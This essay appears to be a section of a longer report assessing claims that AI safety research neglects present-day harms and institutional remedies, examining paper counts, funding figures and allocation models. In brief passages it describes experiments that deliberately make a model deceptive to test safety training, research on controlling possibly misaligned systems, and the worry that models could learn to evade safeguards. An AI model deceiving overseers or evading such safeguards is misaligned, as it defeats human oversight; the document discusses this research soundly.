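Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to measure how far researchers neglect the harms of AI products that people already use. They belong to a project at the Social Science Research Council that campaigns for AI companies to disclose more. They took papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington), and proceeded as follows:

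1. They searched OpenAlex, an open database of research, for titles and abstracts with terms such as "language model" or "GPT", and added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. This gave 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.
2. They picked out papers containing at least one word from a list that included "risk", "bias" and "testing", which roughly halved the number. They then had an OpenAI language model decide which of these were really about safety and reliability, and kept 1,178.
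3. They had a model put each safety paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment, or ethics and bias.
4. They searched titles and abstracts separately for words connected with high-stakes uses and harms.
5. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

After the last step, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (about 4 per cent) were on the high-stakes topics, as were 217 of the universities' 3,578 (about 6 per cent).

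| Topic | Some of the search words | University papers | Company papers | Share classed as safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | misinformation, phishing, spam | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Accuracy | hallucinations, coding errors | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Finance | finance, financial | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Disclosure | model cards, audits | 15 | 7 | 85% |
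| Influence on behaviour | persuasion, sycophancy, addictive | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Commercial uses | marketing, hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 3 | 2 | 94% |

Strauss and colleagues also found that the companies' safety papers were mostly about alignment and about testing models before release, while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. They blame commercial incentives and an ideology centred on existential risk. In their summary, they write that these concerns "have taken precedence" over the problems of systems in use.

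This explanation is an origin critique, and the counts don't test it. If commercial motives were the main cause, we would expect universities, which don't sell chatbots, to have devoted a far larger share of their papers to the missing research than the companies did. The shares were 6 per cent for universities and 4 per cent for companies. A simpler explanation for the universities' low share, which Strauss and colleagues also stress, is that outsiders can't get the records of how people use AI products.

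The accuracy row fits the commercial explanation better. Accuracy is the only topic on which companies published almost as many papers as universities, and it made up twice as large a share of companies' output as of universities'. A chatbot that invents facts is a worse product, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem.

### What could be wrong with the count

In the first table of results, the row labelled as all generative AI research must leave out the safety papers. It adds up to 8,261, not 9,439, and the difference of 1,178 is exactly the number of safety papers. Anyone who relies on the label will calculate the wrong percentages. After the adjustment for authorship, for example, the companies had 255 safety papers, which is 17 per cent of their 1,527 papers but would be 20 per cent of the 1,272 in the mislabelled row.

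The choice of denominator matters more. The 4 and 6 per cent are shares of all papers on generative AI, including those on making models faster or cheaper, but a critic of AI risk research usually wants to know how safety researchers divide their own time. Applying the percentages in the last column of the table to the number of papers in each row gives about 114 safety papers on high-stakes topics. That is about 16 per cent of the two groups' 693 safety papers. The figure is rough, because some papers match more than one topic and the percentages may not refer to the adjusted counts. Still, it makes the neglect look much less severe than the headline figure does.

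The keyword search probably missed relevant papers. A paper on how well a chatbot diagnoses patients counts as medical only if its title or abstract contains one of a few terms such as "hospital" or "clinician". Strauss and colleagues say that none of the papers on influence over behaviour dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with chatbots. But their search words for this topic included "addictive" and nothing about companionship, loneliness or emotional dependence, so the search would have found papers on these relationships only by chance. For 92 papers they had no abstract and could search only the title. The search could also pick up irrelevant papers, such as one on improving a spam filter.

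Even a small rate of missed papers matters when the topic is rare. Together the two groups had 284 papers on high-stakes topics and 4,821 on everything else. Suppose someone read a random 100 of the 4,821 and found that 3 were on a high-stakes topic after all. The search would then have missed about

0.03 × 4,821 ≈ 145

papers, and the true share would be about 8.4 per cent instead of 5.6. Reading 100 abstracts takes a day or two, and a critic who wants to rely on a low count should do it first.

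The language model's sorting is hard to check because Strauss and colleagues name three different OpenAI models for it in different places and don't report how often its decisions matched a human reader's. They used two AI models to estimate the share of papers on testing that dealt with systems already in use. The estimates fell between 15 and 35 per cent, and the models left many papers unclassified. The share was about the same for companies and universities, which weakens the argument that companies are the main problem.

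The choice of institutions probably affects the result most. The eleven are all large and based in the United States, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The count leaves out Chinese companies, European universities, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as METR. It also leaves out most of the hospitals, banks and regulators that might study AI in their own work. When a company works with outside partners, credit for the paper is divided, so a paper by two Microsoft researchers and eighteen hospital doctors adds only a tenth of a paper to Microsoft's total. If research on medicine needs more outside partners than research on alignment, the count will make medicine look more neglected by companies than it is.

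Some errors go the other way. Strauss and colleagues argue from citation counts that companies dominate the field. They acknowledge that their data lack OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which had 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters, so their figures understate the case for the companies' influence.

### Which safety topics companies have reason to neglect

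Counts show what companies have published, but a funder also wants to know what they are likely to publish later, to avoid wasting money on research a company was about to do anyway. Delaney and colleagues therefore considered three incentives that companies could have for each kind of safety research: a better reputation, help in complying with regulation, and a more useful product.

| Kind of research | Papers out of 80 | What companies gain or risk | Prediction in 2024 |
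|---|---|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 | Chatbots become more helpful and less offensive | Companies will keep doing it |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 | They can show customers and regulators that a system is safe | Companies will keep doing it |
| Controlling systems that may be misaligned | 0 | Little, but nothing stands in the way | More, if outsiders show that it works |
| Building small systems with dangerous traits in order to study them | 1 | Bad publicity, new regulation and legal liability | Likely to stay neglected |
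| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Agents that work together well, but blame for failures is unclear | Likely to stay neglected |
| Safety by design, including agent foundations | 2 | Nothing soon | Likely to stay neglected |

The fourth row covers experiments in which researchers, for example, deliberately make a simple model deceptive and then test whether safety training removes the deception, much as biologists experiment on mice. A company that does this produces evidence that its products might be dangerous, which could count against it in court. Yet researchers at Anthropic pioneered the method. Delaney and colleagues also suspect that Anthropic's history and values explain why it had published most of the papers on interpretability. If so, the ideas behind a company can widen its agenda as well as narrow it. Critics who trace the field's priorities to a small circle seldom consider this.

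The main obstacle to work on multi-agent safety is unclear responsibility. If systems from three companies cause an accident together, each company can blame the others. Companies would also have to share information with rivals to test their systems jointly. But Delaney and colleagues expected companies to become more interested in the subject as they sold more agents. Google DeepMind's proposal for networks of agents and OpenAI's new training since the July 2026 incident support this prediction, but neither shows what share of the companies' total effort now goes to the subject.

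Strauss and colleagues also found very little research on the safety of agents. Their agreement with Delaney's team is weaker evidence than it looks, because they took some of their data on Anthropic and OpenAI from that team. Otherwise the two studies, which covered largely the same companies, listed quite different gaps. Delaney and colleagues left out the risks of systems already in use, the main subject for Strauss and colleagues. People who count papers can find gaps only in the categories they thought to include.

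The counts are also easy to get wrong. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because an error in their code left out relevant papers.

### A newer count

Both studies are now out of date, since the later one stops in March 2025. *Whose Safety?*, published in 2026, breaks down safety papers by topic from 2020 to 2025. Over that period, interpretability and other work on understanding models fell from 56 to 33 per cent of the total. Research on attacking, defending and restricting models rose from 18 to 60 per cent, as researchers turned to chatbots. Agent foundations, the theory that Ngo thinks the field neglects, fell from 17.6 to 0.6 per cent.

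The last figure doesn't prove that the field abandoned its hardest questions, though Ngo could cite it that way. The shares are unstable in years with fewer than 50 papers, and the 2020 percentages would fit a total of 34 safety papers, 6 of them on agent foundations. If there were 1,000 safety papers in 2025, 0.6 per cent would also be 6. The theorists could have published as much as before while other researchers joined the field to work on chatbots. The figures also omit what theorists write only on web forums, where much of their discussion takes place.

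According to the same source, nearly half the ethics papers at two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, were about privacy. At FAccT and AIES, two conferences devoted to ethics, researchers also wrote a good deal about governance, accountability and involving the people affected. Anyone who searched only NeurIPS and ICML would conclude that hardly anybody studies these subjects.

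### How much research a topic should get

We can call a low count of studies a gap only once we know how many there should be. That number depends on how important the topic is, how quickly further work becomes less useful, and what each study costs.

A simple model makes this easier to see. Suppose that high-stakes uses of AI account for a fraction w of what there is to gain from research, and everything else accounts for 1 − w. Suppose also that each new paper on a topic is worth less the more papers there already are, so that the next one is worth the topic's importance divided by the number of papers on it. If researchers write N papers altogether and n of them are on high-stakes uses, they have divided their effort best when the next paper would be worth the same on either side:

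w / n = (1 − w) / (N − n)

This gives n = wN, so a topic worth a quarter of the total should get a quarter of the papers. We can now apply two assumptions to the figures Strauss and colleagues collected.

| | Papers on high-stakes topics | Needed if they are worth 5% | Needed if they are worth 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,105 papers on generative AI | 284 | 255 (29 more than needed) | 1,276 (992 too few) |
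| The 693 safety papers | About 114 | 35 (79 more than needed) | 173 (59 too few) |

With the lower estimate of importance, there is no gap in either row. With the higher one, the gap is about 1,000 papers if the total is all research on generative AI, but only about 60 if it is safety research. So the critic has to defend her estimate and say which total she means, because the paper count doesn't determine either.

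Her opponents have the same duty. On this model, anyone who thinks research on generative AI is already divided correctly must believe that medicine, finance, misinformation and the other topics together account for only about 5.6 per cent of what there is to gain. They may have good reasons, for example that doctors and banking regulators will study their own fields. But they should state those reasons, because a figure nobody has defended may only reflect what people happened to find interesting.

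Cost can change the answer completely. Suppose that the topics are worth 25 per cent, but that each study costs five times as much as an ordinary paper because researchers have to follow real patients or customers for months. On the same model, 25 per cent of the money should go to these studies. It buys a fifth as many papers, so their share of all papers should be

(0.25 / 5) / (0.25 / 5 + 0.75) ≈ 6 per cent

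which is almost exactly what Strauss and colleagues found. A count of papers can therefore look like severe neglect when the money is divided correctly. Grant budgets and staff numbers would be better evidence, but companies seldom publish them by topic.

The critic needs a source for her estimate of importance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) may help, because it lists the research problems that more than 100 contributors from 13 countries consider most pressing. The contributors come from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society, so no single group chose the list. But the companies did help choose it, and someone must still decide how important each problem is.

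### One topic put through the tests

Research on the emotional effects of chatbots that act as friends or lovers is a good candidate for undone science. Parents want this research, and some have sued Character.AI, claiming that it designed its chatbots to be addictive and that the chatbots encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on the subject from companies or universities, but they were very unlikely to find any with the search terms they used.

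A critic should therefore first search psychology journals and conferences on human–computer interaction for the topic under other names, such as "companion", "loneliness" and "attachment", and include researchers outside the eleven institutions. If she still found little, she would ask whether anyone had considered the topic and rejected it, and what reason they gave. Companies probably already know something about it, because they measure how long people use their products. They would benefit from withholding the results if these showed that the most attached customers were the most profitable or the most unhappy.

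The research is feasible, but some of it requires the companies' records. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give vetted academics limited samples and let approved auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, with legal protection for those who share. Until something like that exists, a large new foundation grant could pay for surveys and small experiments, but not for a study of how millions of people's conversations change over a year.

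## Technical fixes before institutions, judged from start to finish

A technical fix is an engineering solution to a problem that also has social or institutional causes. Many critics complain that AI risk researchers favor such fixes over work on institutions, meaning the laws, regulators, auditors, agreements and company rules that decide how people build and use AI. After the July 2026 incident, for example, an engineer might build a better monitor for OpenAI's agents, while a lawyer might ask who could have made OpenAI run a monitor on those tests, since it hadn't run one.

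### What the critics want

The best-known version of the complaint is *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), published in *Science*, which called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions". Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. They noted that AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They wanted researchers to take a sociotechnical approach, studying an AI system together with the people and organisations around it. They didn't oppose engineering, and Stanford HAI (2024) reports that Lazar told a workshop a few months later that deep technical work was part of the best hope for setting goals such as safety.

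In a 2025 commentary, *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick warns against solutionism, the habit of reaching for a technical solution without asking whether the problem has been well posed. She thinks safety researchers treat AGI as inevitable, ignore who holds power and leave too much to experts. She points out that societies have limited research on nuclear weapons and human embryos, as well as the uses of that research.

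The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch made a third version of the complaint the same year. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, argue that talk of superintelligence draws money and attention away from the harms of present systems. They add that this suits the companies, because a risk of extinction doesn't threaten near-term profits.

We can sort these complaints by supposing that the field's claims about AI risk are all true.

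| Complaint | Does it survive? | What it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work can't answer some critical questions (Lazar and Nelson) | Yes | Choice of question |
| Researchers should ask whether anyone ought to build AGI (Pi) | Yes | Choice of question |
| Companies influence which questions seem legitimate (Pi) | Yes | People and their funding |
| Probabilities of AI catastrophe are only opinions (Loi and colleagues) | No | Truth |
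| Present harms get too little money (Loi and colleagues) | Yes | Share of resources |

The critics also differ in what they contrast engineering with. A lawyer who studied how to stop a company from releasing a catastrophic system would be doing institutional work, but this would do little to satisfy Loi and colleagues, who mainly want more attention to present harms. So "technical fixes before institutions" is best read as the complaint that too much of the work on preventing an AI catastrophe is engineering and too little concerns institutions. The case for giving more attention to present harms needs a separate argument about whose interests count for how much.

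A critic who makes the narrower complaint can use the main funder's own standard. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says the organisation has tried to equalise marginal returns, so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one area as in another. By that standard, if an extra dollar would do more good in institutional work, the funder has a reason to move money there.

### Weinberg's technological fix

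According to Johnston's *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix* (2018), Weinberg, an American physicist, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 as praise for engineering that could bypass social, political and cultural problems. Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, later recalled thinking of nuclear energy as the ultimate fix because it would end quarrels over scarce raw materials.

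In a lecture the next year, Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, credited large government research programmes with successes such as the nuclear reactor and space radar. He noted that people first had to identify the problems as worth solving and as solvable. Social problems often fail the second test because, as Newberry observes in *Technological Fix*, they are broad and ill-defined and keep changing. A programme that accepts only solvable problems will therefore end up with technical ones, even if everyone in it thinks the social ones matter more, much like the drunk searching under the streetlight in Wentworth's joke. Newberry also quotes Weinberg's admission that technological fixes are "at best temporary expedients".

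Even if AI risk researchers share Weinberg's preference for technical fixes, that doesn't show they got it from him. Several of the field's founders also looked to institutions. Good wanted the United Nations to control a single machine. Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world republic, and Yudkowsky's indefinite pause would need governments to enforce it. In 2024 MIRI put policy ahead of technical research.

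The history suggests that technical questions can attract researchers because they are easier to define than institutional ones. When that happens, their popularity is weak evidence that they matter more. The history doesn't support the claim that the field inherited a faith in engineering.

### What keeps the preference going

Critch (2024), an AI researcher who shares the field's worries, says in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* that researchers like him badly want a technical area that is certain to help, so that they needn't think about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He argues that no technical area, including alignment, is certain to help. This motive would explain why someone trained in computer science might keep preferring technical questions without ever comparing them with the alternatives.

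Calls for proposals could also pass on the preference, because applicants learn from them which questions can get funding. Early in 2025 Coefficient Giving concluded that technical safety research was short of money and people rather than useful lines of research, and published a detailed call. It says this helped to raise its technical giving from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. But it has also invited institutional work. Its *Request for Proposals* with a January 2026 deadline covered policy, law and international coordination, and offered typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year. To show that the calls favour engineering, a critic would need to compare the sums on offer and the number of good applications for technical and institutional work.

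Pi blames company money, saying that when AI companies pay for safety research or hire independent researchers, they influence which questions people think they may ask. This is most plausible for the question of whether anyone should build AGI, since a company trying to build it has little reason to fund research that concludes "no". The professors whom Ahmed and her colleagues studied show that a donor can redirect researchers' work without changing their views. But Pi doesn't compare researchers who take company money with those who don't, which someone could do using the funding statements in published papers.

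Funders may also have a good reason to be wary of institutional work. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written in late 2020, explains that it is often unclear whether achieving a policy goal would help or harm. Stricter rules in America and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy calls this "sign uncertainty" and illustrates it with two grants of $1 million:

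- One grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40.
- The other has the same chance of producing 100 units, but also a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, so its expected value is 0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20.

The possibility of harm halves the grant's value. Open Philanthropy said it met this problem more often in governance than in technical alignment.

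This reason is based on merit, so a fair critic has to answer it. She can reply that technical work has the same problem. If Ngo is right, alignment researchers helped companies build more capable products. Watney's *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* gives another example. Two or three years ago, safety researchers generally favoured including alignment research in models' training text, so that models would understand what people wanted. Many now think that including it can teach models to evade the safeguards it describes. Watney, who now leads Coefficient Giving's AI policy work in Washington, concludes that it is hard to know which technical limits to enforce today. Funders who discount institutional work for this kind of uncertainty should discount technical work too, though perhaps by less.

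### Where the money goes

Critics misdescribe the figure they quote most often. Loi and colleagues write that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to "AI safety research focused on alignment". Their source, a LessWrong post called *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, gives that number as an estimate of everything the foundation had spent on AI safety since 2017, about 12 per cent of its giving. The post counts work on the risks of advanced AI and leaves out subjects such as privacy and fairness, but it doesn't separate alignment from governance. Its examples of large grants include one to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI rather than working on alignment.

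Loi and colleagues also mention the UK's Alignment Project, which governments, companies and philanthropists jointly support, but they give no sum for it. The project does fund alignment by design, so it is a better example of the preference than the $336 million. It still can't show that governments neglect institutions unless we know what they spend on regulators and policy research. Lazar and Nelson's example, the £100 million Britain put into a Foundation Model Taskforce, has a similar weakness, because according to the LessWrong post the taskforce's work was to include international coordination and regulation.

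Coefficient Giving's own pages are more useful, although they cover different things. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives totals for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes training people and starting organisations. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates the foundation's total AI safety giving from its public grants.

| Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
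|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical safety | Coefficient Giving |
| 2024 | $63.6 million | AI safety, estimated from grant records | *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical safety | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
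| 2025 | About $400 million | AI safety, estimated from public grants | *AI safety funder bulletin* |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |

The figures for 2024 differ by more than a factor of three, so a critic and a defender could each choose one that suited them. For 2025, technical safety was about 45 per cent of the $351 million and 39 per cent of the $400 million. The rest paid for security, training, new organisations and presumably some policy work, but neither source gives a figure for governance. The governance share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half.

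Comparing single grants doesn't settle the matter either. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, an alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate as a way of supervising AI. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records a 2025 grant of about $11.5 million over two years to a policy think tank. The alignment grant is about 14 times as large, but it is the foundation's largest AI safety grant ever, so comparing it with an ordinary one exaggerates the difference.

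In 2020 Open Philanthropy listed 37 grants that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, sorted by how much of each grant supported that work. The share was over 90 per cent for 22 of them, including one that paid for work by Hanson, the economist who had argued against the idea of a single winning machine. The list leaves out purely technical grants, so it can't show the balance between technical and governance funding.

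### What is missing

If nobody knows the split, a critic can make a stronger case by naming specific projects that someone wants and nobody has carried out. Insiders have named some. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker says that dozens of projects still need starting, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, more specialised outside auditors, and technology for checking that parties keep to an agreement about AI. These pass the first test for undone science, because people want them.

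Some of these projects are more feasible than others. An outsider could start a scorecard with public documents. Auditors need access that companies may refuse, and checking an agreement requires both the right technology and an agreement already in place. These obstacles don't make the projects hopeless. Open Philanthropy's favourite example of successful governance research began when two foundations paid for a study of the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons as the country broke up. The physicist Ash Carter and others presented it to two American senators, who helped to pass a law in 1991, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. This is only one case, and most policy reports achieve far less.

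Loi and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about what longtermists neglect. They think abuses of human rights could weaken democracies, which would then cooperate less well and fail to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. In their view, longtermists neglect this route because it is longer and harder to model than misalignment. They admit that showing how common such a bias is would take empirical research. A critic should also check whether political scientists already study the links in this chain under other names. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that safety engineers have long used sociotechnical methods, so some of the missing work may exist outside AI risk research. Strauss and colleagues' counts don't help much here, because they sorted papers by topic and not by whether the remedy was technical or institutional.

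Why the gap exists matters when we judge the people involved. According to the post about grantmakers, Coefficient Giving has received no good applications for many of these projects and has too few staff to find founders for them. If so, the foundation has noticed the institutional questions but lacks the capacity to pursue them.

### What defenders can answer

The best reply is that institutions need technical tools. A law against dangerous AI systems does little unless someone can tell which systems are dangerous, and a treaty is weak if nobody can detect cheating. Many technical projects are therefore part of institutional work. Coefficient Giving's governance call includes "technical AI governance" as a topic, which is one reason the two kinds of work are hard to count separately.

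This reply shows that institutions depend on engineering, but engineering also depends on institutions. A better monitor, for example, helps only if a company runs it, and someone has to decide whether companies must. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, an AI safety researcher describes safety as a common good that companies have too little incentive to pay for, and says that alignment doesn't solve this. A company could decline to use even a perfect alignment method in the hope of saving money.

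Defenders can also say that governance work has grown and has its own donors. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds much AI safety work, lists liability laws, certification of data centres and limits on AI's speed of development among his priorities. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million in 2025 and supported policy advocacy in America, which it describes as underfunded. Loi and colleagues themselves complain that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed an adviser with a senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI. The placement may have given one donor too much influence, but it hardly suggests that institutions are neglected. The growth still doesn't show that governance work gets the right share, because technical work has grown quickly too.

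Audit laws and voluntary accords on AI arrived in 2026, which defenders can offer as proof that institutions are catching up. We should ask what research these measures rely on. An audit needs at least three things:

1. **A test.** Researchers have developed many tests of what one AI system can do, but the July incident suggests that such tests can underestimate a group.
2. **An independent tester.** Pi says the same donors often fund both the organisations that test AI systems and the policy groups that recommend testing. This doesn't make the tests wrong, but it is a reason to study who should pay auditors.
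3. **A consequence.** Someone must decide what happens when a system fails, and a voluntary accord leaves most of that to the companies.

The first question is mostly technical and the other two are mostly institutional. AI researchers can learn from older professions such as accountancy, which have long experience of independence and enforcement. But they would have to find out which lessons apply to AI, and they would need to do that research even if new laws were passed.

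### Dividing the next budget

The arguments so far leave a funder unsure how valuable institutional work is. Some invented figures show that she may still have reason to move money. Suppose that technical work is twice as valuable as governance work, which could follow from the halving in Open Philanthropy's example. Suppose also that returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of the money spent on an agenda adds the same amount of value. If T units go to technical work and G to governance, the total value is

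2 ln T + ln G

and the next unit is worth 2/T in technical work and 1/G in governance. Out of 100 units, the funder now spends 90 on technical work and 10 on governance. The next unit is then worth 2/90 ≈ 0.022 in technical work and 1/10 = 0.1 in governance, or 4.5 times as much. She should move money until the two are equal, which happens at about 67 to 33. The gain would be as large as if she had kept the old split and increased the whole budget by 22 per cent.

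On this model, technical work should still get most of the money if it is twice as valuable, but a 90 to 10 split is justified only if technical work is nine times as valuable.

The same reasoning can also count against the critics. If the present split is 40 for technical work and 60 for governance, the next unit is worth 2/40 = 0.05 in technical work and 1/60 ≈ 0.017 in governance, so the funder should move money towards technical work. Coefficient Giving's published figures are consistent with either case.

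A foundation dividing its budget between technical safety and governance should also count what others spend. Suppose two-thirds of all spending should go to technical work and one-third to governance. If companies already spend 100 units on technical safety and the foundation has 80, the total is 180, of which 120 should go to technical work and 60 to governance. The foundation should therefore spend 20 on technical work and 60 on governance. If it considered only its own budget, it would spend about 53 and 27. This is probably the critics' best argument about money, because companies have good commercial reasons to pay for some technical safety research and little reason to pay for research on how to regulate them. However, much company research improves products and may do little to prevent a catastrophe, so the foundation shouldn't count all of it.

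Loi and colleagues would distrust this exercise because they think such formulas disguise guesses as knowledge. They have a point about logarithms, which make the first money spent on any subject look enormously valuable even if nobody yet knows how to study it. But the model can still show what people have to believe to defend a split, even without exact figures.

### Four remedies

If the funder accepts that the balance may be wrong, she could pay for a study, reserve a budget, let outsiders help set the agenda, or try to follow Kitcher's ideal of "well-ordered science".

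A study would take the least work. The funder bulletin lists 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025. At half an hour per grant, one person could sort them into technical, institutional or mixed in 113 hours, or about three weeks. The foundation could do it more accurately because it also knows about its unpublished grants. The result would show whether the split between technical and institutional grants is closer to 90 to 10 or to 40 to 60, which determines the direction of any change. It wouldn't show how valuable the work was.

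A reserved budget protects a subject from being crowded out in each round of grants. Ten per cent of Coefficient Giving's expected AI spending in 2026 would be about $100 million. According to the post about grantmakers, a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, so the foundation would need at least three more, and it often fails to fill such jobs. Starting organisations from nothing also takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications. If the foundation had to spend the money anyway, some of it would go to weak projects or to engineering projects relabelled as governance.

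If outsiders set the research agenda, insiders would no longer be judging their own questions. Pi praises the consultation before the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which gathered contributions from over 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, though mostly from Europe and America. Asking people is fairly cheap, but whoever turns 10,000 answers into a research programme has a great deal of influence. Involving outsiders could also slow decisions down. Coefficient Giving recently approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation, and no public consultation could move that fast.

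Kitcher, the philosopher who argued that a scientific community does better if some of its members work on the less likely theory, proposed a more demanding standard in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He called science well ordered if its agenda matched the priorities that representatives of society's different views would agree on after deliberating. They would learn from experts what research could achieve, learn from each other what people need, and revise their wishes before agreeing. He meant this as an ideal for judging real arrangements, not as a proposal to convene such a group for every grant.

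| Remedy | What it could correct | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned study | Ignorance of the present split | A few weeks of work | Vague categories, unpublished grants |
| Reserved budget | Good projects that lose every round | Staff to find and check projects | Weak or relabelled projects |
| Outside agenda-setting | Insiders' blind spots | Time, and money for participants | Outsiders know too little, or insiders ignore them |
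| Well-ordered science | Priorities that affected people would reject | Very high if done in full | Nobody agrees on who represents whom |

The study should come first, because every other remedy depends on its result. If it finds that governance gets less than a third of the relevant money, counting what companies spend, the funder could reserve a small budget for three years. She could ask a panel that includes lawyers, economists and people from affected groups to choose the questions, then check its choices against Kitcher's ideal by asking what someone who lost out would say after hearing the reasons. While her budget is growing, she could change the balance with new money alone, without cutting existing technical work.

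She should also say at the start what would make her stop, as she might for any long shot. With auditing, for example, she could ask whether regulators, courts or companies had used any of the findings, and whether independent experts thought the research had changed what anyone should do. If the answer to both questions was no after three years, she should close the reserved budget, even if the critics could still explain well how the preference for engineering arose.
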